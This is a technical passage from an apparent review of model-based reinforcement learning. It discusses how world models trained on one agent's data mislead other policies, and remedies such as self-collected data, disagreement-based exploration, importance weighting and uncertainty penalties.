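Sharing the model nearly removed the handicap in a task with a hopping robot but left a large one in a task with a four-legged robot. When a passive agent used a frozen copy of the active agent's final model, the loss of performance again varied between tasks. So a model accurate enough for the agent that trained it may still mislead another agent learning the same task. Dann and colleagues found a similar result with simulators fitted to one agent's data.

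Starting a passive agent with the active agent's weights did not improve its performance. For tandem agents, even a small change from the active agent's starting weights eventually led to a large difference in performance, although this test used only one run. Small differences between policies seem to grow during training until the agents visit different places, and data that corrected one agent's mistakes no longer correct the other's.

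### Which recorded data helped

Skilled data alone were a poor substitute for self-correction. Chen and colleagues found that passive agents trained only on the later, more skilled half of the active agent's buffer had models with a much higher loss and scored even lower than those trained on the whole buffer. The smaller amount of data can't be the only reason, because an equally large mixture of both halves generally gave better results. In the maze, though, the early half gave better results than the mixture late in training. The active agent had solved the maze early, so the later half mostly repeated the same route, and including it probably made the data less varied.

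Exploration data helped more. In another experiment, the active agent collected data by seeking situations where several models disagreed, while a second policy learned the task from the same data. Passive agents trained on this data generally did better than the active agent that collected it. In some tasks, they matched an ordinary active agent trained on task rewards.

In harder tasks, pure exploration wasted too much data on irrelevant behaviour. Agents trained on it did much worse than those trained on task data when they had to make a four-legged robot run or a robot arm pick up and place an object. Chen and colleagues therefore also rewarded the collecting agent for a mixture of task success and exploration:

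$$r = w_{\text{task}}\,r_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{expl}}\,r_{\text{disagreement}}, \qquad w_{\text{task}}+w_{\text{expl}}=1$$

The mixed reward kept exploration closer to the goal. The best exploration weight was 0.5 for the running robot and 0.9 for the maze and the pick-and-place task. Weights were compared only on these three tasks, and the best value has to be found by trial.

### A small amount of self-collected data

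The remedy Chen and colleagues tested most widely was to let the passive agent act for itself at regular intervals. Each time, it collected 2,000 steps with its current policy and added them to the active agent's buffer. They chose intervals that made the added data equal to 1%, 10% or 50% of the original buffer.

Adding 10% largely restored the active agent's performance and clearly reduced the model's loss on the passive agent's own test paths. Adding 1% worked less reliably. In a few tasks the scores fluctuated widely, and some agents did worse than passive agents with no data of their own. Chen and colleagues suggest that performance rose after each addition and then fell as the model overfitted to the fixed data, or that so few new rollouts acted mainly as noise.

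The needs of the tasks differed, so they also tried collecting data only when the model seemed unfamiliar with the agent's behaviour. The signal was an out-of-distribution ratio:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{world-model loss on the current policy's test episodes}}{\text{world-model loss on rollouts in the replay buffer}}$$

The loss combines errors in predicting the latent state, observation, reward and end of the episode. Its size varies between tasks, so a fixed threshold for the raw loss would not work for all of them. Dividing the loss on new episodes by the loss on the buffer makes the tasks more comparable. A ratio of 1 means that the model is as accurate on the agent's current behaviour as on its training data.

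Every 5,000 steps, the passive agent ran four test episodes. If the ratio was above 1.35, it collected another 2,000 steps. Across the 31 tasks, these extra steps added an average of 5.67% to the buffer, ranging from nothing in two tasks to 20% in an image-based reaching task. Scores were similar to those with the regular 10% schedule.

The exact threshold mattered little in the three tasks where Chen and colleagues varied it. A threshold of 1.2 collected about 10% without much improvement, while 2.0 made training less stable. 1.65 did about as well as 1.35 with less data, but they chose 1.35 in case other tasks were harder.

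The figure of about 6% understates how many steps the agent takes in the real environment, because it leaves out the test episodes. In the maze, each episode lasts 500 steps, so four of them take about as many steps as one round of data collection, and the agent has to run them even if it then collects nothing. Checking less often would reduce the number of test steps. Chen and colleagues note that a measure requiring no test episodes would be better still.

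The ratio can also be misleading. It rises if the agent moves into a part of the environment with more unavoidable error, and it can stay low if failure ends an episode quickly. In the road-crossing game Freeway, a collision sends the agent back to a familiar starting point before large errors can accumulate. Chen and colleagues saw a passive agent do badly there despite a low model loss, and the adaptive rule never triggered any data collection.

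In the 10% result, the passive agent's own data remained a small minority of the buffer, unlike in Ross and Bagnell's even split. The split probably matters less for DreamerV3 because its neural network can fit old and new data together much better than a linear model can.

### Whose data, or how much?

In those experiments, the agents that collected their own data also had more data in total. *WoVR*, which trains robot policies inside a video model, includes a more direct comparison. It first trains the model on rollouts from the original policy, then adds either more rollouts from that policy or rollouts from a version improved inside the model. The table gives average success rates on two sets of ten simulated robot tasks, where the original policy succeeded 50% of the time.

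| Rollouts used to train the video model | Success of the final policy |
|---|---|
| 1,500 from the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 from the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the original policy and 1,000 from the improved one | 82.5% |

A thousand extra rollouts from the original policy raised success by 1.7 percentage points, while a thousand from the improved policy raised it by 6.7. The source of the data seems to have mattered more than the amount, although refitting the model partway through policy training may also have contributed.

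The training curves support this interpretation. Before the refit, the policy's success inside the model kept rising while its success in the actual test environment lagged behind, which suggests that the model had come to overestimate how well the policy would perform. After the refit, the gap narrowed.

*WoVR* needed only one refit, but even one can be inconvenient on a physical robot, so it skipped this step in its real-robot experiments. Instead, it trained the model on rollouts from policies saved at several stages of imitation training, so that the data covered a wider range of behaviour from the start.

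Two other recent robot systems also train the world model on the policy's rollouts. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) adds the new policy's successes and near-successes after each round of reinforcement learning. Near-successes can help the model learn which small mistakes make a task fail. *VLAW* (2026) adds both successes and failures from the real robot, and keeps training on the large, varied dataset that the model started with. The stated purpose of keeping the original data is to avoid overfitting to the limited new data. That dataset resembles DAgger's fixed exploration source, but VLAW lacks DAgger's guarantee.

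### Errors that the agent's own data leave in place

When an agent collects data by acting on its plans, it corrects a mistake in its model only if the mistake makes a plan look attractive. Suppose the corridor agent has never stepped left, and its model makes one of three predictions about what happens when it steps left from cell 40.

| Predicted result of "left" in cell 40 | Does the planner choose it? | After more own-policy data |
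|---|---|---|
| A jump to cell 99 | yes | the agent lands in cell 39 and the model learns from it |
| A step to cell 39 (correct) | no | the prediction has no new evidence behind it |
| A fall back to cell 0 | no | the error may remain indefinitely |

Once the errors that make other actions look better are gone, the agent always walks right and earns the full reward. Its predictions are perfect on its own path, so a rule that collects data when behaviour is unfamiliar would collect nothing more. But a random agent's rollouts would still reveal every remaining error near the start.

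DAgger's fixed exploration data can fill such gaps, depending on where the data come from. If $\nu$ is the random agent's visitation distribution, half of each new batch comes from that agent, so the model's average error on the random agent's data is at most twice its average error on the mixture. But this improvement comes from continuing to collect random data. If the exploration data came from an expert who always walks right, DAgger would not guarantee this for steps to the left.

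Chen and colleagues report lower model losses, but they measured each agent only on its own test paths, so these losses are not evidence of improvement on random data. Such a loss can fall because the model has learned about new places or because a better policy has stopped visiting them. To distinguish these explanations, one could save the model before and after adding the agent's own data and test both versions on the same rollouts, some from a random agent and some from the earlier policy. Ross and Bagnell did not run that test for the helicopter, and *WoVR* compares data sources only by task success.

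Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider ran the closest direct test, using DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 agents that had collected their own data until their rewards settled at a high level. The image-based models still predicted poorly 30 steps ahead, so collecting data until the reward stops rising doesn't ensure accurate long predictions, even along the agent's own path. But they tested the agents only after training, so the results don't show how much the agents' own data had reduced the error on either kind of rollout.

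An agent's own data may also become less varied as its policy improves. Besides its simulated tests, *Beyond Validation Loss* compared rollouts from early and final policies on a real robot that pushes a T-shaped block and sees it only through a wrist camera. Two world models were trained on the same human demonstrations, plus 200 rollouts from either the early or the final policy. Both were tested on 100 rollouts from five intermediate versions of the policy, and neither had trained on data from those versions.

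The model trained on the early version's rollouts predicted the next four frames with a PSNR of 27.9 decibels, compared with 26.8 for the model trained on the final version's rollouts. Each model then predicted four more frames from its own output, and the scores fell to 25.2 and 24.1. In both cases, the second model's squared error was about 29% larger.

Related simulations may explain why the final version supplied less useful data. Late in training, the policy became more reliable from some starting positions but no longer succeeded from others in any of 32 attempts. On the real robot, the early version also succeeded more often in a single attempt, so its rollouts may have been more useful for reasons other than variety.

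## Can deliberate exploration produce broader data?

When an agent collects data only by pursuing its task, it avoids actions that its world model predicts are useless, so it never tests those predictions. Exploration methods reward the agent, for a time, for visiting parts of the environment its world model hasn't learned. The resulting data usually cover more of the environment and make the model more useful for new tasks. Only a few studies have tested whether the model also predicts other policies' rollouts better, and they found mostly small improvements.

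### Plan2Explore

An agent can't compute its model's error in a place it has never visited, so it needs a substitute. A common one is ensemble disagreement, the spread among the predictions of several models trained on the same data. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, used it to build Plan2Explore, a version of Dreamer (the predecessor of DreamerV3) that explores without a task:

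1. Record a few episodes of random actions.
2. Train the world model on all the data so far.
3. Train an ensemble of small networks on the same data. Each receives the world model's latent state and an action, and predicts the features of the next image.
4. Train an exploration policy inside the world model, with the ensemble's disagreement as its only reward.
5. Run this policy in the real environment, add the rollouts to the data and return to step 2.
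6. After exploration, pick a task. Train a network to predict the task's reward from the stored rollouts, then train a task policy inside the world model.

If $\mu_k(s,a)$ is the prediction of the $k$th network and $\bar\mu(s,a)$ is the average of all $K$ predictions, the disagreement is their variance:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mu_k(s,a)-\bar\mu(s,a)\big)^2$$

Sekar and colleagues used five networks, but this example uses three. Suppose three models of the corridor have learned only from the data of an agent that always steps right. In cell 40, they agree on what stepping right does, but their predictions for stepping left still depend on their random initial weights.

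| Action in cell 40 | Predicted cells | Mean | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right" | 40.9, 41.0, 41.1 | 41 | 0.01 |
| "Left", never tried | 36, 41, 43 | 40 | 13 |
| "Left", after several tries | 38.9, 39.0, 39.1 | 39 | 0.01 |

The untried step earns 1,300 times as much exploration reward as the familiar one. Once the models have trained on the results of that step, the extra reward is gone, and the policy has to try other steps to earn more.

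Because the exploration policy trains in imagination, it can learn to head for unfamiliar situations that are many steps away. Sekar and colleagues also tested a version that could look only one step beyond the recorded states. On a pendulum swing-up task, a policy learned from Plan2Explore's data had an average return of 793 out of a possible 1,000, compared with about 1 for a policy learned from the one-step version's data.

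### Results on new tasks

Sekar and colleagues compared several ways of collecting data on 20 simulated control tasks with image observations. The first two columns below give results for task policies trained entirely inside the model, with no further data. The last column gives results for Dreamer, which received the task's reward throughout and used it to guide data collection.

| Task | Plan2Explore | Random actions | Dreamer |
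|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 tasks | 564 | 342 | 695 |
| Running (simulated cheetah) | 784 | 1 | 889 |
| Turning an object with a finger (hard version) | 271 | 464 | 436 |
| Walking on four legs | 183 | 130 | 921 |

Random actions did better than Plan2Explore in four of the tasks. One was balancing a pole, where the scores were almost equal. The other three used a robotic finger. This is surprising because PlaNet, a related agent, needed purposeful data to spin an object with the finger.

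A separate experiment with the cheetah comes closest to testing what a task agent's data lack. Dreamer collected data while learning to run forward. Sekar and colleagues then trained new policies inside its model to run backward, flip forward and flip backward. These did about as badly as policies trained on random data, and Plan2Explore did better on all three tasks. Because the experiment measured reward, it shows that the forward runner's model was a poor basis for other behaviour, but it doesn't show which predictions were wrong.

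### Pure noise

An older form of curiosity rewards the agent for prediction error, the difference between what the model predicted and what happened. An agent rewarded this way can get stuck on anything random. Suppose a button displays 0 or 1 with equal probability. The prediction that minimizes expected squared error is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every press, so the agent gets the same reward however often it presses the button.

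Disagreement among the models should fade with more data, because they all converge on the same average. If each model trains on its own random resample of $n$ recorded presses, the variance across their estimates is about $0.25/n$, which is 0.0025 after 100 presses and 0.000025 after 10,000.

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, tested this with images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, but an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. After training, the prediction-error reward was still higher for 1s than for 0s, while the disagreement reward had fallen almost to zero for both. They also put a television in a simulated maze, where the agent could press a button to show a random picture. An agent with the disagreement reward learned to reach its goal better than one with the prediction-error reward. Without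 the television, the two did about equally well.

### Shared mistakes

Disagreement can also be low when every model is wrong. For a true outcome $y$, the average squared error of the models splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k(\mu_k-y)^2=(\bar\mu-y)^2+\frac{1}{K}\sum_k(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2$$

Disagreement between the models reflects only the error that differs from model to model. The agent can't observe the error they share without trying the action.

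The cart from the second section shows how such an error can arise. Suppose every member of the ensemble has the form $\hat x'=ax+bu$ and starts with both weights near zero. On data from an agent that always plays $u=-0.8x$, gradient descent brings them all to about $a=0.30$ and $b=-0.24$. They all fit the data perfectly but have the wrong sign for the effect of a push. For $x=1$ and $u=1$ they all predict 0.06, but the true value is 1.4. Larger random starting weights would make their predictions differ, and exploration needs this disagreement.

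A shared design can cause the same problem. Corridor models with the mirrored action input all predict that a step left from cell 0 leads to cell −1, so the agent has no reason to discover the wall. In Plan2Explore, the ensemble members also share one image encoder. If it maps an unfamiliar scene to a familiar latent state, they all receive the same misleading input, and their predictions may closely match even though they are wrong.

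### Staying near the boundary

An exploring agent can also waste effort on imagined situations so far from its data that the model's predictions about them are meaningless. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (AAAI 2026), Liu, Peng and colleagues try to keep a DreamerV3 agent near the edge of the region where its model is reliable. They call this edge the knowledge boundary and estimate it from the disagreement among five small networks.

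The agent adds a multiple of the disagreement to the task reward, which draws it towards the boundary, and discards imagined rollouts that go too far beyond the boundary. Disagreement normally rises with each imagined step, so the method keeps a separate running mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ for each step $t$, and flags a state if its disagreement exceeds $\mu_t+2\sigma_t$. If at least a quarter of a rollout's states are flagged, the policy does not train on that rollout. A single threshold for all steps gave worse results.

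On six control tasks, the agent scored an average of 608, compared with 457 for DreamerV3. In a driving simulator, it covered an average of 502 metres, compared with 391 for DreamerV3. Its total crash severity was higher, but about the same per metre. Exploration and filtering each helped alone, and using both worked best. The gains might be smaller elsewhere, because Liu and colleagues chose control tasks where DreamerV3 does much worse from images than from true states, and Atari games where it struggles.

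Liu and colleagues' evidence for broader data is a two-dimensional plot of latent states from 500 driving steps per agent. The exploring agent's states cover a larger area, but the two areas are not directly comparable if each agent's states come from its own encoder. Liu and colleagues did not test either model on another policy's rollouts.

### Exploring across environments

Plan2Explore changes only the agent's behaviour. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* introduces WAKER, an algorithm that also chooses the environment for each episode, such as steeper ground or a room with more blocks. WAKER's results therefore concern shifts in both behaviour and environment.

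The theory behind it explains why seeking out errors should help with policies nobody has specified yet. Let $e(\pi)$ be the model's average total-variation error on the states and actions that $\pi$ visits inside the model. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for some future task and $\hat\pi$ the one that the model considers best. With rewards between 0 and 1, two applications of the simulation lemma limit the loss from using $\hat\pi$:

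$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big[e(\pi^*)+e(\hat\pi)\big]\;\le\;\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,e(\pi^{\text{expl}})$$

Here $\pi^{\text{expl}}$ is the policy for which the model's error is largest, so the errors for the other two policies can't be larger. The task no longer appears on the right-hand side. If the model is accurate for $\pi^{\text{expl}}$, it is accurate for every policy, including a random one. In practice, the agent can't find this policy exactly and has to use disagreement in place of the true error.

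WAKER applies the same idea to environments by looking for the one where this error is largest. It picks an environment at random 20% of the time and otherwise favours those where the ensemble disagrees most. The table gives average scores in the worst 10 of 100 randomly drawn environments for policies trained inside the model after exploration. Each column combines a way of acting with a way of choosing environments.

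| Task | Plan2Explore, WAKER | Plan2Explore, uniform | Random actions, WAKER | Random actions, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Sorting blocks with a car | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Walking on uneven ground | 818 | 749 | 244 | 224 |
| Hopping on uneven ground | 342 | 279 | 9 | 10 |

Choosing the environments helped in most cases, but replacing random actions with Plan2Explore helped far more. Training only in the most complex environment worked poorly, with a score of 0.04 in the second task.

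*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* also tested cross-policy error by measuring prediction error on rollouts from capable task policies that had not supplied the training data. In the worst 10% of rollouts, WAKER's models had lower image errors than models trained on uniformly chosen environments. However, the improvement came from the choice of environments rather than from a change in the agent's behaviour.

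### Cheaper ways to widen the data

Adding noise to a skilled agent's actions can broaden the data without an ensemble. *Beyond Validation Loss* describes DART, a method that disturbs an expert's actions during recording so that the demonstrations include the states that follow. If the corridor agent replaces 20% of its actions with random ones, it steps left 10% of the time and needs about 125 steps to reach the end instead of 100. Over 1,000 crossings, it steps left about 125 times in each cell. Long retreats would still be almost absent, so noise mainly adds data about what happens just off the usual path.

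Random starting states also widen coverage, but outside a simulator a robot has to travel to them. *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2024) presents MoReFree, an agent that moves back and forth between starting and goal states and explores with Plan2Explore's disagreement reward. Maps of its replay buffer show broader coverage than maps of several other methods' buffers, with extra data near the start and the goal. These maps show only the places visited, so they would not show which actions are missing from the data.

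An agent can also set itself goals in places it has rarely visited. In the corridor, it could count its visits to each cell, walk to the least-visited one and act at random there for a while. It would reach any cell within 100 steps, whereas a random walker needs about 10,100 to cross the corridor. This requires a policy that can reach a chosen goal and, with camera images, a measure of similarity, since exact counts are useless when no two images are identical.

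A group of different policies may cover more than any one of them, but their average success rates do not show how varied they are. Suppose one policy succeeds half the time from each of two starting positions, and another always succeeds from the first position and never from the second. Both average 50%, but in 32 attempts from each position, the first policy will almost certainly succeed at least once from both, and the second policy only from one. *Beyond Validation Loss* uses this many-attempt success rate to detect the late narrowing of policies described in the previous section. A developer who wants varied data might therefore keep some earlier versions of a policy to collect it.

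Varied instructions can have a similar effect. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) had one model look at a robot's table and propose tasks, such as pushing or stacking an object, while a second model controlled the arm. Small changes in wording often changed the robot's behaviour a lot, and they used this to make the data more varied. The robot could collect data for up to eight hours without supervision.

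They then trained video world models on different data and tested them on clips sorted by what happened in them. The scores are perceptual distances between predicted and real images, so lower is better.

| Event | Human demonstrations, 6 hours | Human play, 6 hours | Robot play, 6 hours | Robot play, 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
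| Sliding object | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| Collision | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.076 |

Compared with six hours of demonstrations, six hours of robot play lowered the distance by 14% to 18% for the three kinds of mishap. It also lowered the distance by 2% for successes, so the broader data did not make the model worse at predicting them.

### Curiosity data and held-out policies

Hansen and Wang provide the most direct comparison of exploration data with other data. When adapting a model to ten new tasks, they also collected 50 rollouts per task with a curious agent. This agent simulated several possible futures 32 steps ahead and carried out the one with the strongest warning signal, as measured by the decode-and-encode check described in the second section. Raw signals of this kind rise whenever a scene moves quickly, so Hansen and Wang divided the signal by the amount of motion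 to keep the agent from simply seeking fast movement.

The test data below are half expert rollouts and half human play. The middle column gives the gain in decibels over repeating a still frame, and the last gives the score of a planner that used the model.

| Data from the new tasks | Prediction gain | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| Random agent | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| Curious agent | +3.00 | 0.325 |
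| Expert agent | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human players | +3.89 | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | +4.02 | 0.390 |

The curious agent's model predicted slightly better than the expert's, even though half of the test data came from experts and none came from the curious agent. Its advantage over the random-data model was also small, at 0.34 decibels, which means the random-data model's squared error was about 8% larger. The task scores average only three episodes per task, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

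Most of the other studies did not make this kind of comparison.

| Work | Main evidence | Error on other policies' data? |
|---|---|---|
| Sekar and colleagues | returns on new tasks | no |
| Pathak and colleagues | game scores, how often a robot touched objects | no |
| Liu and colleagues | task rewards, a plot of latent states | no |
| *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* | returns in the worst environments | yes, on task policies |
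| Yin and colleagues | image errors by type of event | partly; sorted by event, not policy |
| Hansen and Wang | image errors and task scores | yes, on experts and people |

*Learning to See through Action* (2026) uses a separate, unseen test set for a curious robot, but mainly to measure how well the robot's vision model reconstructs images. Reconstruction quality doesn't show whether a model can predict the effects of actions.

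### Coverage against relevance

Full coverage is rarely practical. If each of a robot arm's seven joints has ten distinguishable positions, the arm has ten million poses. Visiting each one once at ten steps per second would take more than eleven days. Trying different actions in each pose or interacting with objects would take even longer.

Exploration therefore has to leave most things out, and disagreement is a poor guide to what matters because it rewards any situation the model has yet to learn, whether or not a task will need it. For the four-legged robot, Plan2Explore's data led to a walking score of 183, compared with 921 for an agent that collected data for walking. Chen and colleagues likewise found that harder tasks needed a mixture of exploration and task reward. Broad data can also use up a model's capacity, as in the car example, where improving accuracy on rocks reduced accuracy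 on the road.

Hansen and Wang's task scores show the same conflict. The curious agent's data gave slightly better predictions than the expert's, but the expert's data gave better planning. Hansen and Wang point out that a planner mostly needs accurate predictions in the narrow region where the task takes place. Human play gave the same task score as the expert's data and much better predictions, so relevant data doesn't have to come from experts.

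A random agent's rollouts also give a biased measure of breadth. A model trained on exploration data could score worse on these rollouts than one trained on random data, because part of its training data came from places the random agent never reaches.

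## What can be done with data already collected?

Developers can't always collect more data. A robot may be in use elsewhere, or trying new actions may endanger patients or passengers. In offline reinforcement learning, a policy trains entirely on a fixed dataset, so there are no new rollouts to correct the world model's mistakes.

Some methods change how the model learns from the dataset, which can narrow the gap by lowering the model's error on another policy's data. Other methods leave the model unchanged and limit how much the agent relies on it, which makes the gap less harmful without narrowing it.

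### Importance weighting

The usual loss weights each state-action pair by how often the old policy visited it. If the model will have to predict the results of a new policy, a developer can multiply each recorded error by the density ratio between the two policies:

$$w(s,a)=\frac{d^{\text{new}}(s,a)}{d^{\text{train}}(s,a)}$$

If $e(s,a)$ is the model's error on a pair, the weighted average over the old data equals the plain average over the new policy's data:

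$$\sum_{s,a} d^{\text{train}}(s,a)\,w(s,a)\,e(s,a)=\sum_{s,a} d^{\text{new}}(s,a)\,e(s,a)$$

The model then trains as though the new policy had collected the data. In the car example, 99% of the data came from the road. For a driver who will spend half the time on rocks, each rock record gets a weight of 50 and each road record a weight of about 0.5. The best single prediction of the distance falls from 9.94 metres to 7, the same as with balanced data. With a model this simple, weighting that narrows the gap for one policy widens it for another.

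Large weights also make the result depend on very few records. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 moves from one cell of the corridor, and the new policy steps left half the time.

| "Left" moves among the 1,000 | Weight of each "left" | Weight of each "right" | Effective sample size |
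|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.56 | 360 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.50 | 20 |
| 0 | undefined | 0.50 | none |

The third row corresponds to an agent that acts at random 1% of the time, as DreamerV3 does. Each of its five "left" moves counts as much as 200 "right" moves, so one faulty sensor reading among them could spoil the model. Another dataset of the same size might contain three "left" moves or eight, which would make their total weight 300 or 800. Capping the weights reduces this instability but brings back part of the original mismatch.

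### Weighting towards the current policy

A policy that trains inside a model keeps changing, so the ideal weights change too. Fang and Lan (2024), in *Learning from Random Demonstrations*, present ADEPT, which updates the weights as training goes on. Its world model is a diffusion model, a network that generates the next state by removing noise step by step. The policy practises on short rollouts that start from recorded states. The model then retrains on the original dataset, with each record's error multiplied by

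$$\frac{\pi_{\text{current}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a\mid s)}$$

This weight is only part of the density ratio, which also includes how much more often the new policy reaches the state $s$. If two drivers use the same throttle everywhere, every record gets a weight of 1, even if one spends far more time on rocks.

Fang and Lan tested ADEPT on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data from simulated robots, where a score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert. On data from random policies, adding ADEPT to IQL, an offline method, raised the average score across three robots from about 8 to 26. Most of that gain could come from having a world model at all, since plain IQL has none. In a separate test on one robot, which compared ADEPT with a diffusion model trained only once, the weighting helped IQL noticeably on random data but not on data from more skilled policies. It helped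 another algorithm, SAC, on all three datasets. Fang and Lan report rewards rather than prediction errors, so we can't tell how much the weighting narrowed the gap.

Wang and colleagues use a related method for agents that are still collecting data. They give a weight to each earlier policy in the replay buffer rather than to each record. The weight is inversely proportional to $\xi_i$, the average total-variation distance between the actions of the $i$th earlier policy and those of the current one:

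$$w_i=\frac{1/\xi_i}{\sum_n 1/\xi_n}$$

If three earlier policies differ from the current one by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, they get 57%, 29% and 14% of the weight. The current policy then gets a weight at least as large as any of theirs, and all the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. Training only on the current policy's data would match that policy's behaviour best, but each policy takes too few steps for a model to learn from.

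On three simulated robots, the weighted model had a much smaller one-step error on the current policy's fresh data than a model trained with equal weight on all data in the buffer. Weighting raised a simulated humanoid's reward from 4,148 to 5,885. Giving less weight to older data, regardless of how the policies behaved, raised it to 5,198 at best. The weights also determined where the imagined rollouts started, so the better model may not explain the whole gain in reward.

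This method narrows the gap between the buffer and the current policy, but it could easily widen the gap on a random agent's data. The agent's earliest policies are nearly random, so they usually differ most from the current one and get the least weight. In the car example, suppose half the buffer comes from rocks but the current driver is on the road 99% of the time. Weighting the data towards that driver moves the model's prediction from 7 metres back to 9.94 and nearly doubles its error on rocks.

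Weighting can also remove data the model needs. In the cart example, data from an earlier, gentler controller made it possible to separate the effect of a push from the cart's own motion. If those data got no weight, a model that left out the push could again fit the rest perfectly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their model may generalize less well and be poorly suited to exploration. Neither they nor Fang and Lan tested a weighted model on random rollouts.

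### Equal errors across demonstrators

Clark and colleagues try to make a model reliable for policies nobody has specified yet. Their method needs data from several demonstrators and a record of who supplied what. If $R_i(\theta)$ is the model's average error on the $i$th demonstrator's data, the loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}R_i(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_M(\theta)\big)$$

The second term penalizes a model that predicts some demonstrators much better than others. Suppose one model has errors of 0.10 and 0.50 on two demonstrators, and another has errors of 0.30 and 0.35. The first has the lower total, 0.60 against 0.65. With $\beta=5$, the first model's loss rises to 0.80 while the second's stays at about 0.65, so training now favors the second.

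The technique is called risk extrapolation because equal errors on the training demonstrators extend to some new demonstrators. Suppose a new demonstrator's visitation distribution is twice the second demonstrator's minus the first's, which is possible as long as no frequency is negative. The error on the new data is then twice the second error minus the first, which is 0.9 for the first model and 0.4 for the second. If a model's errors on all the training demonstrators were exactly equal, its error on any such combination would be the same.

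Clark and colleagues used trained policies as the demonstrators, with five in each dataset, and tested the models on demonstrators that had supplied none of the training data. Models trained with the penalty gave higher probability to the held-out data, both on average and for the worst-predicted demonstrator, across all three simulated robots and all three skill levels. The improvement was largest when the training data came from experienced demonstrators, where unpenalized models generalized worst. Both kinds of model were tested on the same held-out data, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result. This is direct evidence that changing the loss alone can lower cross-policy error.

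Policies trained in the penalized models earned the highest reward on six of the nine datasets, but reward was not closely related to how well a model predicted held-out demonstrators. When Clark and colleagues started the imagined rollouts in states from datasets the model had never trained on, no setting produced a good policy, probably because those states were too different from the training data.

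### Short rollouts from real states

The remaining approaches mostly try to keep the agent away from the model's errors rather than correct them. *When to Trust Your Model* introduced one of the oldest, MBPO (Model-Based Policy Optimization), which trains a policy on short rollouts from recorded states. On a four-legged robot, it did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million.

The theory behind MBPO explains when the model is worth using at all. As before, $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far the new policy's actions differ from the old one's. Let $\epsilon_{m'}$ be the model's error on the new policy's data. With rollouts of $k$ steps, the real return can fall below the return estimated from the rollouts by at most

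$$2R_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k}\,\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{k\,\epsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

As $k$ grows, the first term shrinks because the data reflect more of the new policy's behaviour, and the second grows because the model can make errors at more steps. Adding a step lowers the total if $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$ exceeds $\epsilon_{m'}$. If the model's error is 90% of the policy change and $\gamma=0.99$, the best length is 11 steps.

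In the worst case, $\epsilon_{m'}$ equals the error on the old data plus $2\epsilon_\pi$, so it is always larger than $\epsilon_\pi$ and, by the formula, it is best not to use the model. *When to Trust Your Model* justifies short rollouts with its finding that real models generalize better than this worst case. So even a method designed to limit reliance on the model needs the model to be fairly accurate for policies close to the old one.

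MBPO is still a common starting point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that once the model is reliable enough, training often uses 5 to 20 times as many imagined steps as real ones, and that the real steps guard against the model's bias. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) replaces the fixed rollout length with one that adapts to where the model seems reliable.

### Penalties and stopping rules

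MBPO was designed for agents that keep collecting data. For fixed datasets, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, add a penalty to the reward inside the model:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u(s,a)$ estimates how wrong the model may be about the pair, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that estimate is weighted. In an earlier example, a planner chose an unfamiliar plan with a predicted value of 15 and a true value of 10 over a familiar plan worth 12. A penalty of 4 on the unfamiliar plan would have reversed that choice. The same penalty would also have made the agent reject an unfamiliar plan that really was worth 15.

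The justification is a version of the simulation lemma that averages over the states a policy visits in the model instead of in reality. If $u$ is never smaller than the model's total-variation error and $\lambda=\gamma R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, then

$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\right]$$

where the average is over rollouts in the model. The penalized return is therefore a cautious estimate that a policy can't inflate by exploiting the model. The required penalty is severe, though. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, $\lambda$ is 99, so an uncertainty of just 0.01 cancels almost the largest possible reward for a step.

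In practice, Yu and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by trial. To compute $u$, they train several networks that each predict a mean and a spread for the next state, and take the largest spread. They acknowledge that this $u$ has no guarantee. It can penalize places that are simply random, so an agent using a car model would keep avoiding windy ground even after the model had learned everything predictable about it.

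The most relevant test used the replay buffer of a four-legged robot that had learned to run straight ahead. The new task was to run at a 30-degree angle. The best recorded episode would have earned 2,312 on this task. A policy trained with the penalty averaged 2,531, and one trained without it averaged 14. The penalty also improved the score on 11 of 12 D4RL datasets. On the other, which combined skilled and mediocre data from the one-legged Hopper, it lowered the score from 56 to 24.

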